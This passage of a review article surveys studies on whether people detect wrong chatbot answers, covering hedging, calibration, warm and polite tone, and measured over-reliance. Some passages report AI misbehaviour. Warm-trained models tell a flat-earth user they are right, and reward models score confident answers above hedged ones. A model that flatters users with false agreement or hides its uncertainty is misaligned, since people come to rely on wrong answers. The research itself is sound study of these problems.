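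Models from late 2025 still had trouble with false premises. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with predecessors from about 18 months earlier and found little or no improvement in resisting hallucination. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking a false claim when a user stated it directly, but no better when the user asked a leading question based on it. More recent models guess less often when they do not know the answer, as Artificial Analysis found with Gemini 4. That does not show whether they also correct false premises more often, or whether they still correct them when they have to be brief.

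### Whether people prefer the accurate answers

Fluency can be a misleading sign of accuracy. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate answers from four early AI search engines for fluency and usefulness, and check whether the citations supported them. The engines whose answers seemed more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences.

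Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less fluent and less responsive to the question. The study covered only four engines, so the pattern could also be a coincidence, and all four are now obsolete.

Newer evidence is more favorable to readers' preferences. Berenstein found that a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, strongly predicted its overall resistance to hallucination, so voters tend to favor the more factual models. However, Dora notes that the most popular models there are not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination.

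The rating was almost unrelated to how well models resisted misinformation in the user's question. Berenstein suggests that people prefer models that don't contradict them. If so, their preferences are a poor guide when the model should correct the user.

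## What confident, hedged and friendly wording does to belief

A chatbot can give the same false answer as a certainty, a guess or a piece of friendly advice. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence in an explanation depended strongly on how sure it sounded. Such wording helps readers only if it differs between right and wrong answers or prompts them to check.

### Hedging answers at random

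In an early experiment on hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. They could look things up wherever they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were right.

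One of these three groups saw no hedged answers. For another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
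|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Wish to use the system, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI and their agreement with it, and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on all three, none statistically reliable. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute them to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often attributed them to conflicting information or a hard question, which may explain why the effects differed.

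The group without AI did best, since half of the AI's answers were wrong and nearly everyone in that group searched the internet instead.

Kim and colleagues also analysed the questions the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. This lets us estimate discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) if we count an answer as accepted when the participant's final answer matched the AI's.

| Answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
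|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 92% | 56% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answers | 95% | 67% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect of hedges placed at random. But people who saw first-person hedges seem to have been better overall at judging which answers were right than people who saw none, even on answers without a hedge. They couldn't have used the hedges to identify wrong answers, so the hedges probably prompted them to look elsewhere. People in the first-person group said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers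 and 23% of the others. These estimates are imprecise, though, and some of the difference between groups may be due to chance.

Random hedges also look better here than they would with a more accurate chatbot. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, a first-person hedge would have lowered their accuracy on an answer from about 87% to 85%, and an impersonal hedge from 89% to 80%.

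The experiment also recorded clicks, which did not match what people said about their sources. Depending on the group, participants said in 64% to 72% of cases that they had based their answer on their own reading of the pages the AI linked to, but they clicked a link in only 31% to 35% of cases. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the pages. One wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

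### Plain answers sound certain

Hedges can help readers only if models use them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the instructions didn't ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, at most 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Other instructions drew out more, but confident phrases appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in only 14%. The wording was somewhat informative, since confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32% (guessing would have scored 25%), but nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong.

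To see how people react to such wording, Zhou and colleagues invented a game in which an AI agent called Marvin answers questions about the capitals of obscure countries. In one version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's") or plain ("The answer is"), but only about 10% of the time when it was a hedge. A model that never expresses doubt will therefore sound certain even when its answer is made up.

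In other versions of the game, people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. When Marvin's answers sounded confident only if they were right and hedged only if they were wrong, people learned to use the wording, and after 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

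A few confident mistakes hurt people's later choices more than a few hedged right answers did. In one version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds, and his wording matched his accuracy from then on. People chose well 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% of the time in the later ones. When he instead hedged five right answers early on, they chose well 66% of the time in the early rounds and 98% in the later ones.

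Each version had only 25 players. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have made the rest look like better learners. Chatbot users also rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right, so they would learn more slowly, if at all.

Training may explain why models avoided hedges. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters during training. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. The people whose ratings it was based on also chose hedged texts less often than plain ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made participants less keen to use the system. A developer who wants satisfied users has a reason to leave hedges out, even when hedges would make those users more accurate.

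### How well current models' confidence tracks their accuracy

Both of these studies used answers from 2023, and newer models are better at estimating their own chances of being right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the replies with the Brier score:

B = average of (p − y)²

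Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each scoring 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 0.367.

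The Brier score measures both accuracy and how well confidence matches correctness, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time, and 83% confidence on every question would have given it a score of about 0.14. It did better than that, so its confidence must have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Models tended to give 25% confidence on questions that were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

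How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy varies a great deal with the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. On a task of spotting AI-generated portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

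On some tasks, most models' confidence still doesn't match their accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models guessed an author's age, the confidence of five of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether they were right. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), where models judged whether a text contained a hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time on one type of hallucination at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

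*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a strong link between models' confidence and their accuracy across several sets of questions, particularly in models that reason before they answer. Asking a current model how sure it is will therefore often help a user judge whether its answer is right, but it is hard to tell when that confidence is misleading.

A model that is right 82% of the time and always gives its confidence as 82% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. These tests also asked models for a number, so they don't show how often current models express doubt unprompted, or whether phrases like "I think" appear more often in their wrong answers.

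### Conversational delivery

Wording can also affect belief without expressing any level of confidence. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether people believe a chatbot more when it talks more like a person. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information. Some participants got answers in a more conversational style than others. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives one example of the false information, the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

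Participants trusted the more conversational version more, even when the information was badly wrong. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. (The machine heuristic that Sundar described earlier increases trust in machines by making people think of them as objective.) Conversational replies weakened the negative belief, and trust rose as a result. This was a bad reason to trust the answers more, because the ability to hold a conversation has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer.

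The experiment also tested a verification tool. Some participants had no tool, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. One group could choose whether to click it, and the other had to click it to continue. Each combination of the two styles and four tool conditions had about 60 people.

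McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. That share is fairly low, given that the check took one click and people knew they were testing the system. People who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with, but the compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click.

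All the participants received false information, so lower trust was always an improvement. The results therefore can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more willing to believe both. They also can't show whether people trust a true answer more after checking it, as a good verification tool should ensure.

### Politeness

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024), Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Some students had no help, some had a chatbot with a neutral tone and some had a polite one. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and hallucinated on the other nine, where one of the four options always matched the hallucination. Students found out after each question whether they had answered correctly.

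The researchers had a chatbot create the polite answers by adding phrases such as "with respect" to the neutral ones. For example, when asked who designed Hearst Castle in California, the chatbot either correctly named Julia Morgan or credited Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant.

Pak and colleagues report that a polite chatbot made students slightly better at telling right answers from hallucinations and more cautious about accepting answers in general. They report that students chose the chatbot's right answer 64% of the time with the neutral version and 62% with the polite one, and chose its hallucinated answer 25% and 20% of the time. These percentages seem to be shares of all 30 questions, not of the right answers or hallucinations the chatbot gave. Students with the neutral chatbot scored 68% on the quiz. If they had accepted only 64% of its right answers, they could have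 scored at most 67%, even if they had found the correct option every time they rejected a hallucination.

Converting the shares into numbers of questions gives a different picture of how trusting the students were.

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted, of 21 | Hallucinations accepted, of 9 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19.2 (91%) | 7.5 (83%) | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Polite | 18.6 (89%) | 6.0 (67%) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

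Students were much more inclined to accept answers, and much worse at spotting hallucinations, than the published measure of bias suggests. But the benefit of politeness looks larger. It reduced the number of hallucinations the average student accepted by one and a half out of nine, and the small drop in acceptance of right answers was not statistically reliable.

It is unclear why politeness would help. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, so they may have read its answers more closely. Pak and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a polite chatbot could have had the same effect. The rewriting may also have made the answers sound less certain. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ends by saying that his contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which could make readers suspicious. If other hallucinations acquired similar phrases, hedging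 caused some of the apparent effect of politeness.

Earlier research on etiquette has produced mixed results. In a flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman and Miller, people performed as well with a polite but unreliable aid as with a rude but reliable one, and trusted the two equally. The Radboud study found a similar trade-off between fluency and errors. Guyton and colleagues later found that people performed better with less polite automation, perhaps because it made them more willing to rely on the machine, which helps only when the machine is right.

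### Whether a friendly tone is a sign of error

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found some evidence that friendlier chatbots make more mistakes. If they do, readers could treat a warm tone as a warning. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 user conversations, instructing it to make them warmer but keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

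The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief that the user stated. When a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat, a warm model sympathised and told them they were right, while the original model corrected them.

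Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests the warmth caused the decline.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% in both cases, and the other two models did slightly worse with the original replies than with the warm ones. They conclude that the drop in accuracy comes from training on casual conversations that are unlike the test questions.

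The two controls had opposite results, perhaps because the experiments differ in scale. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may be easier to damage with any kind of training. In their tests, the smallest model was the only one whose general knowledge declined.

Shi and colleagues also found some harm from warmth, which seems riskier when a model uses it everywhere than when it fits the task. When they used training examples that resembled the tests, warm training left scores on TruthfulQA almost unchanged. But all three models got worse on MASK, which tests whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise says. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with warm training, and to 42% when the tone of the training examples varied with the task. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its accuracy on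 trivia fell from 73% to 62%. It scored highest on trivia when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

Even if Ibrahim and colleagues are right, tone is a poor cue to whether an answer is wrong. Suppose half of all answers come from a plain chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, and half from a warm one that is wrong 27% of the time. The warm chatbot gives 57% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, and the ratio of those shares is 1.2. Verbosity, itself a weak cue, had a ratio of about 1.4. Someone who uses only the warm chatbot learns nothing from its tone, because its right answers are just as warm as its wrong ones.

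Users have better reason to be suspicious when a chatbot agrees with something they have just said, especially if they are upset. When messages contained both a false belief and an emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals'. Users may be less critical than usual in that situation. Yazan (2026) found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong.

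### When a hedge is informative

Unlike a tone, a hedge can be used for some answers and not others. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one about 5%. A user who checks only the hedged answers checks 15% of all the answers, and these contain 60% of the errors. If the chatbot hedges all 1,000 answers, each hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as if it had hedged none.

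In this example, the chatbot hedges wrong answers six times as often as right ones. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of only about 1.7 for 2023 models. Current models should be able to do better, at least on questions where their stated confidence tracks their accuracy.

Hedges that track accuracy are the only wording here that clearly helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the players in Marvin's game became almost perfect at using them. Blanchard and colleagues cite similar evidence from a more realistic setting, where matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Random hedges and politeness may have helped indirectly, by making people search or read more carefully. That can work only when people have something to check against or know enough to notice a mistake, and the effect may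 fade as the wording becomes familiar. Conversational and warm wording made people believe wrong answers more, and nothing suggests it helps anyone tell which answers are wrong.

A hedge on every answer might still remind people to check, but it couldn't tell them where to start.

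## What people do when the AI's advice is wrong

Someone who rates a false answer as accurate may not act on it, so some experiments record what people do with wrong advice, such as which answer they submit or which product they choose.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so the model made up answers and was nearly always wrong.

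In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using saved answers from the model. In the repeat, the share of questions declined was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested whether money makes people more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much like AI summaries in search results. In the others, participants had to request it.

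| Advice | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, with reminders of the payment | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
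| Automatic, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among people who were not paid for accuracy, AI advice reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% on average. With the advice, they answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

Their scores are about what they would get by copying the saved answers. One of the 18 answers, that the turtle is green, counted as correct. Another, that a football team wears white with dark blue trim, would have earned credit if the participant wrote only "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore get between 6% and 11% right.

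In one experiment, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid participants. People who declined to answer account for little of this difference. Even if all of them had reported zero confidence, unpaid participants without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they did answer.

People ignored unrequested advice about as often as advice they had asked for, even though someone who requests an answer has already decided to consider it. But unpaid participants who had to request advice did so for about nine in ten questions, which left little room for showing it automatically to have a larger effect.

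When AI advice was available, payment raised the share of correct answers by between 5 and 8 percentage points in all three experiments. People who had to request advice did so less often when money was at stake, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. People who received advice automatically also did better when paid, so they must have rejected more of it. Marcoccia and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on how often people said "I don't know".

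Even when paid, people with AI declined too few questions. Under this payment rule, people can expect to make money only on answers that are more likely to be right than wrong. With automatic advice, the average participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents without AI. Overconfidence may explain this better than carelessness, since someone who thinks an answer has a 74% chance of being right expects to make money by giving it. Larger sums might have had more effect.

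### Wrong answers that people can check

People who can't remember a film have little to reason about. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead used puzzles that people can solve by thinking but that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

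In their three experiments, 1,372 people gave about 9,600 answers to seven such puzzles. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Following hidden instructions, the chatbot gave the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong.

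The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% measures that influence better, though it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If access to the chatbot changed answers only on the puzzles where people consulted it, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers when the chatbot was wrong and about 46 more when it was right.

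Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of the advice was wrong. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate with and without the chatbot, but it hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice.

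In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and immediately learned whether they were right. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after consulting | 88% | 92% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting | 80% | 58% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
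| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

People who received payment and feedback got better at telling right advice from wrong advice, whereas a general warning may only make people warier. But they also improved a great deal without the chatbot, so much of the gain probably came from working harder on the puzzles. Wrong advice still left them 19 points below what they achieved alone, compared with 12 points for people without payment or feedback. (The figures for solving puzzles alone are less precise, because each person had only one such puzzle.)

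Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only in combination, but other evidence suggests that feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no less likely to be persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong.

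### Objections to "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people delegate part of a task but keep thinking, as they do when using a calculator. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. In another 20% of cases, people rejected the advice and solved the puzzle. The researchers count this as offloading, though the term fits poorly because these people did the work themselves.

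The term describes a way of thinking, but these percentages show only which answers people gave. Someone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer counts as having surrendered, whether they worked through its explanation and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading the explanation. Someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation isn't counted. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that outcomes alone can't separate rational reliance from blind compliance.

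Surrender also overlaps with automation bias. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. But their experiments measured specific errors on one type of puzzle.

They accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they also argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments using seven puzzles can't establish this. Blanchard and colleagues think researchers still need to show that people scrutinise an organisation's chatbot less than they would a search engine or their other usual sources.

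### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, gave people a task closer to everyday use, in which most of the AI's answers were right and people could ask more questions. The 90 participants made five choices, each between two SUVs, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. In the fifth choice, the tool often got one car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

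On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with AI and 92% with search), and the AI group took about half as long. On the fifth, 93% of the search group chose the right car, compared with 47% of the AI group.

People in the AI group did not catch the tool's error about a large SUV's cargo space. The tool's replies varied, and people's choice of car depended on which reply they got. Of the 30 who asked only one question, the 23 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and the 7 who got a right answer chose the right one. The wrong figure was oddly small for a large SUV, but nobody who saw it asked about that car's cargo space again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

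In a second experiment, all participants used an AI tool, and some saw highlighting on figures that the model rated as uncertain. On the hard choice, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% to 58% of those with it. The highlighting led more people to ask a follow-up question, which suggests that many were willing to check once they knew where to look.

### How people who overrely behave

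To find out what people do before they accept a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, mostly students, who used GPT-4 for three tasks. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

The researchers planted plausible errors in the model's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and instructed the model to defend them. In the article and trip tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. In the ranking task, they measured it as how much worse a participant did with the model than without it.

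A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for patterns that were associated with high or low overreliance.

| Behavior | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
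| Starting (article and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the model (ranking) | Went back to the model's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Went to specific places and changed the wording |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, typed and deleted text in the chat, then accepted the answer | No distinct pattern |

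The people who hesitated had apparently noticed a reason for doubt, but they accepted the misinformation anyway. Some asked follow-up questions first, but they were asking the same model that had made the error, and it had been instructed to stand by its answer. The evidence for this pattern comes from only nine people.

The other patterns are also tentative, since each appeared in only one or two tasks. Some may result from the scoring, because people who paste more text also paste more of the planted errors. The time limits also encouraged copying by making it hard to finish without the model. People who pasted whole paragraphs were therefore not necessarily careless, but anyone who pastes text without reading or editing it has no chance to correct its errors.

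### When good advice doesn't help

People can also make the wrong decision when the model they use can give the right answer. In a study by Bean and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, members of the public used leading AI models to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek in ten medical scenarios. They did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

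A user can make a wrong decision even when the model can solve the case from a full description. The user may leave out an important symptom, so the model receives an incomplete description. Or the model may mention the right condition, but the user overlooks it, misunderstands it or prefers another suggestion.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a model identifies the condition in 90% of cases when it has all the relevant facts. If users supply those facts 70% of the time, and accept the right suggestion 70% of the time when they get it, they will reach the right answer this way in 44% of cases.

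Besides relying too much on AI, users can err by rejecting a correct suggestion, and telling those who do to be more skeptical could make things worse. Testing a model alone is also a poor guide to how well people will do with it, because the testers give the model the facts and record its answer directly.

### Whether accepting the advice was sensible

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than current models are on ordinary questions. In Oumi's analysis, Google's AI summaries were accurate 91% of the time. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three leading models, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. Participants didn't know the researchers had arranged for the AI to fail. If they assumed it was about as reliable as the chatbots they normally use, accepting its answers was a sensible default, and by the cost-of-checking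 rule many would not have been worth checking.

Such a default can work well. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot solved 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it, even though half of the advice was wrong. If people with access behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, they would solve 69%. Access would lower the share of puzzles they solved only if more than about 64% of the advice was wrong.

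The same goes for the car choices. If the hard comparison had come up once in 20 choices instead of once in five, the AI group would have been right about 93% of the time, roughly as often as the search group, and in half the time.

These experiments don't show that relying on AI is irrational or usually makes people less accurate. The objection weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' main result the most, because a person who gets an answer from a source that seems reliable has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying it to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Their participants' average confidence of 76 out of 100 was far too high, but it would be too low for people using a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

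People in these experiments usually followed the AI's advice when it was wrong, and they would probably reject an even smaller share of wrong advice if errors were rarer.

A trusting default also doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice give a d′ of about 0.6. In the third, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Some of this reflects a lack of effort, since people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they were given payment and feedback. Even then, they followed more than half of the wrong advice on puzzles they could have worked out for themselves.

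The objection applies less to the car experiment, because the tool made the error without being instructed to, and only after several routine comparisons. It doesn't apply to Bean and colleagues' study, because they planted no errors.

Trusting an AI by default works only as long as the AI is reliable, and the main risk is that people may not notice when it isn't. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong.

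## Stated checking compared with recorded checking

To find out whether people check AI answers as much as they say, researchers need people's own reports of their checking and a record of what those same people did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) collected both from 199 people, who answered questions with a chatbot's help while a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

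### Six questions and a log of every site

The questions were multiple choice and hard to answer from memory. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mosquito, which spreads deadly diseases but doesn't eat people.

The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, with links to sources. The questions it got wrong were chosen at random. Its answers appeared automatically, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button that ran a Google search, or use any other site or chatbot.

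The chatbot's tone, neutral or warm, was also assigned at random. The warm version gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and offered to explore the topic further.

At the end, participants had to write how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. The researchers sorted these replies by what participants said about checking. The table compares the replies with logged visits to sites other than chatbots and AI summaries.

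| | Always, or on all six questions | Sometimes | Not mentioned, or on no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written replies | 33 (17%) | 115 (58%) | 51 (26%) |
| Logged visits to non-AI sites | 82 (41%) | 54 (27%) | 63 (32%) |

According to the logs, more than twice as many people checked constantly as said they did. At least 49 of the 82 people who visited a site on every question either said they check only sometimes or didn't mention checking. Other people reported more checking than the extension recorded. At least 12 of the 63 people who didn't visit any non-AI site said they check, though some of them may have used another AI tool.

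The two counts are not strictly comparable. The researchers asked how people decided whom to trust, not how often they checked, so the 51 who didn't mention checking didn't deny doing it. Someone who wrote that they look things up when an answer seems doubtful belongs in the middle group, even if all six answers seemed doubtful to them. The extension recorded which page was open, but not whether anyone read it or compared it with the chatbot's answer. A participant who ignored the chatbot and googled the question therefore counts as having visited a site, just like one who was testing the chatbot's claim.

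In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 148 people mentioned checking, and about 144 opened at least one outside page, counting AI tools. The paper doesn't report how many did both, so the two groups may not be the same people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedging, people claimed to have read the linked pages about twice as often as they clicked a link. This overstatement may have been easier to see because Kim and colleagues asked about a particular action right after each question.

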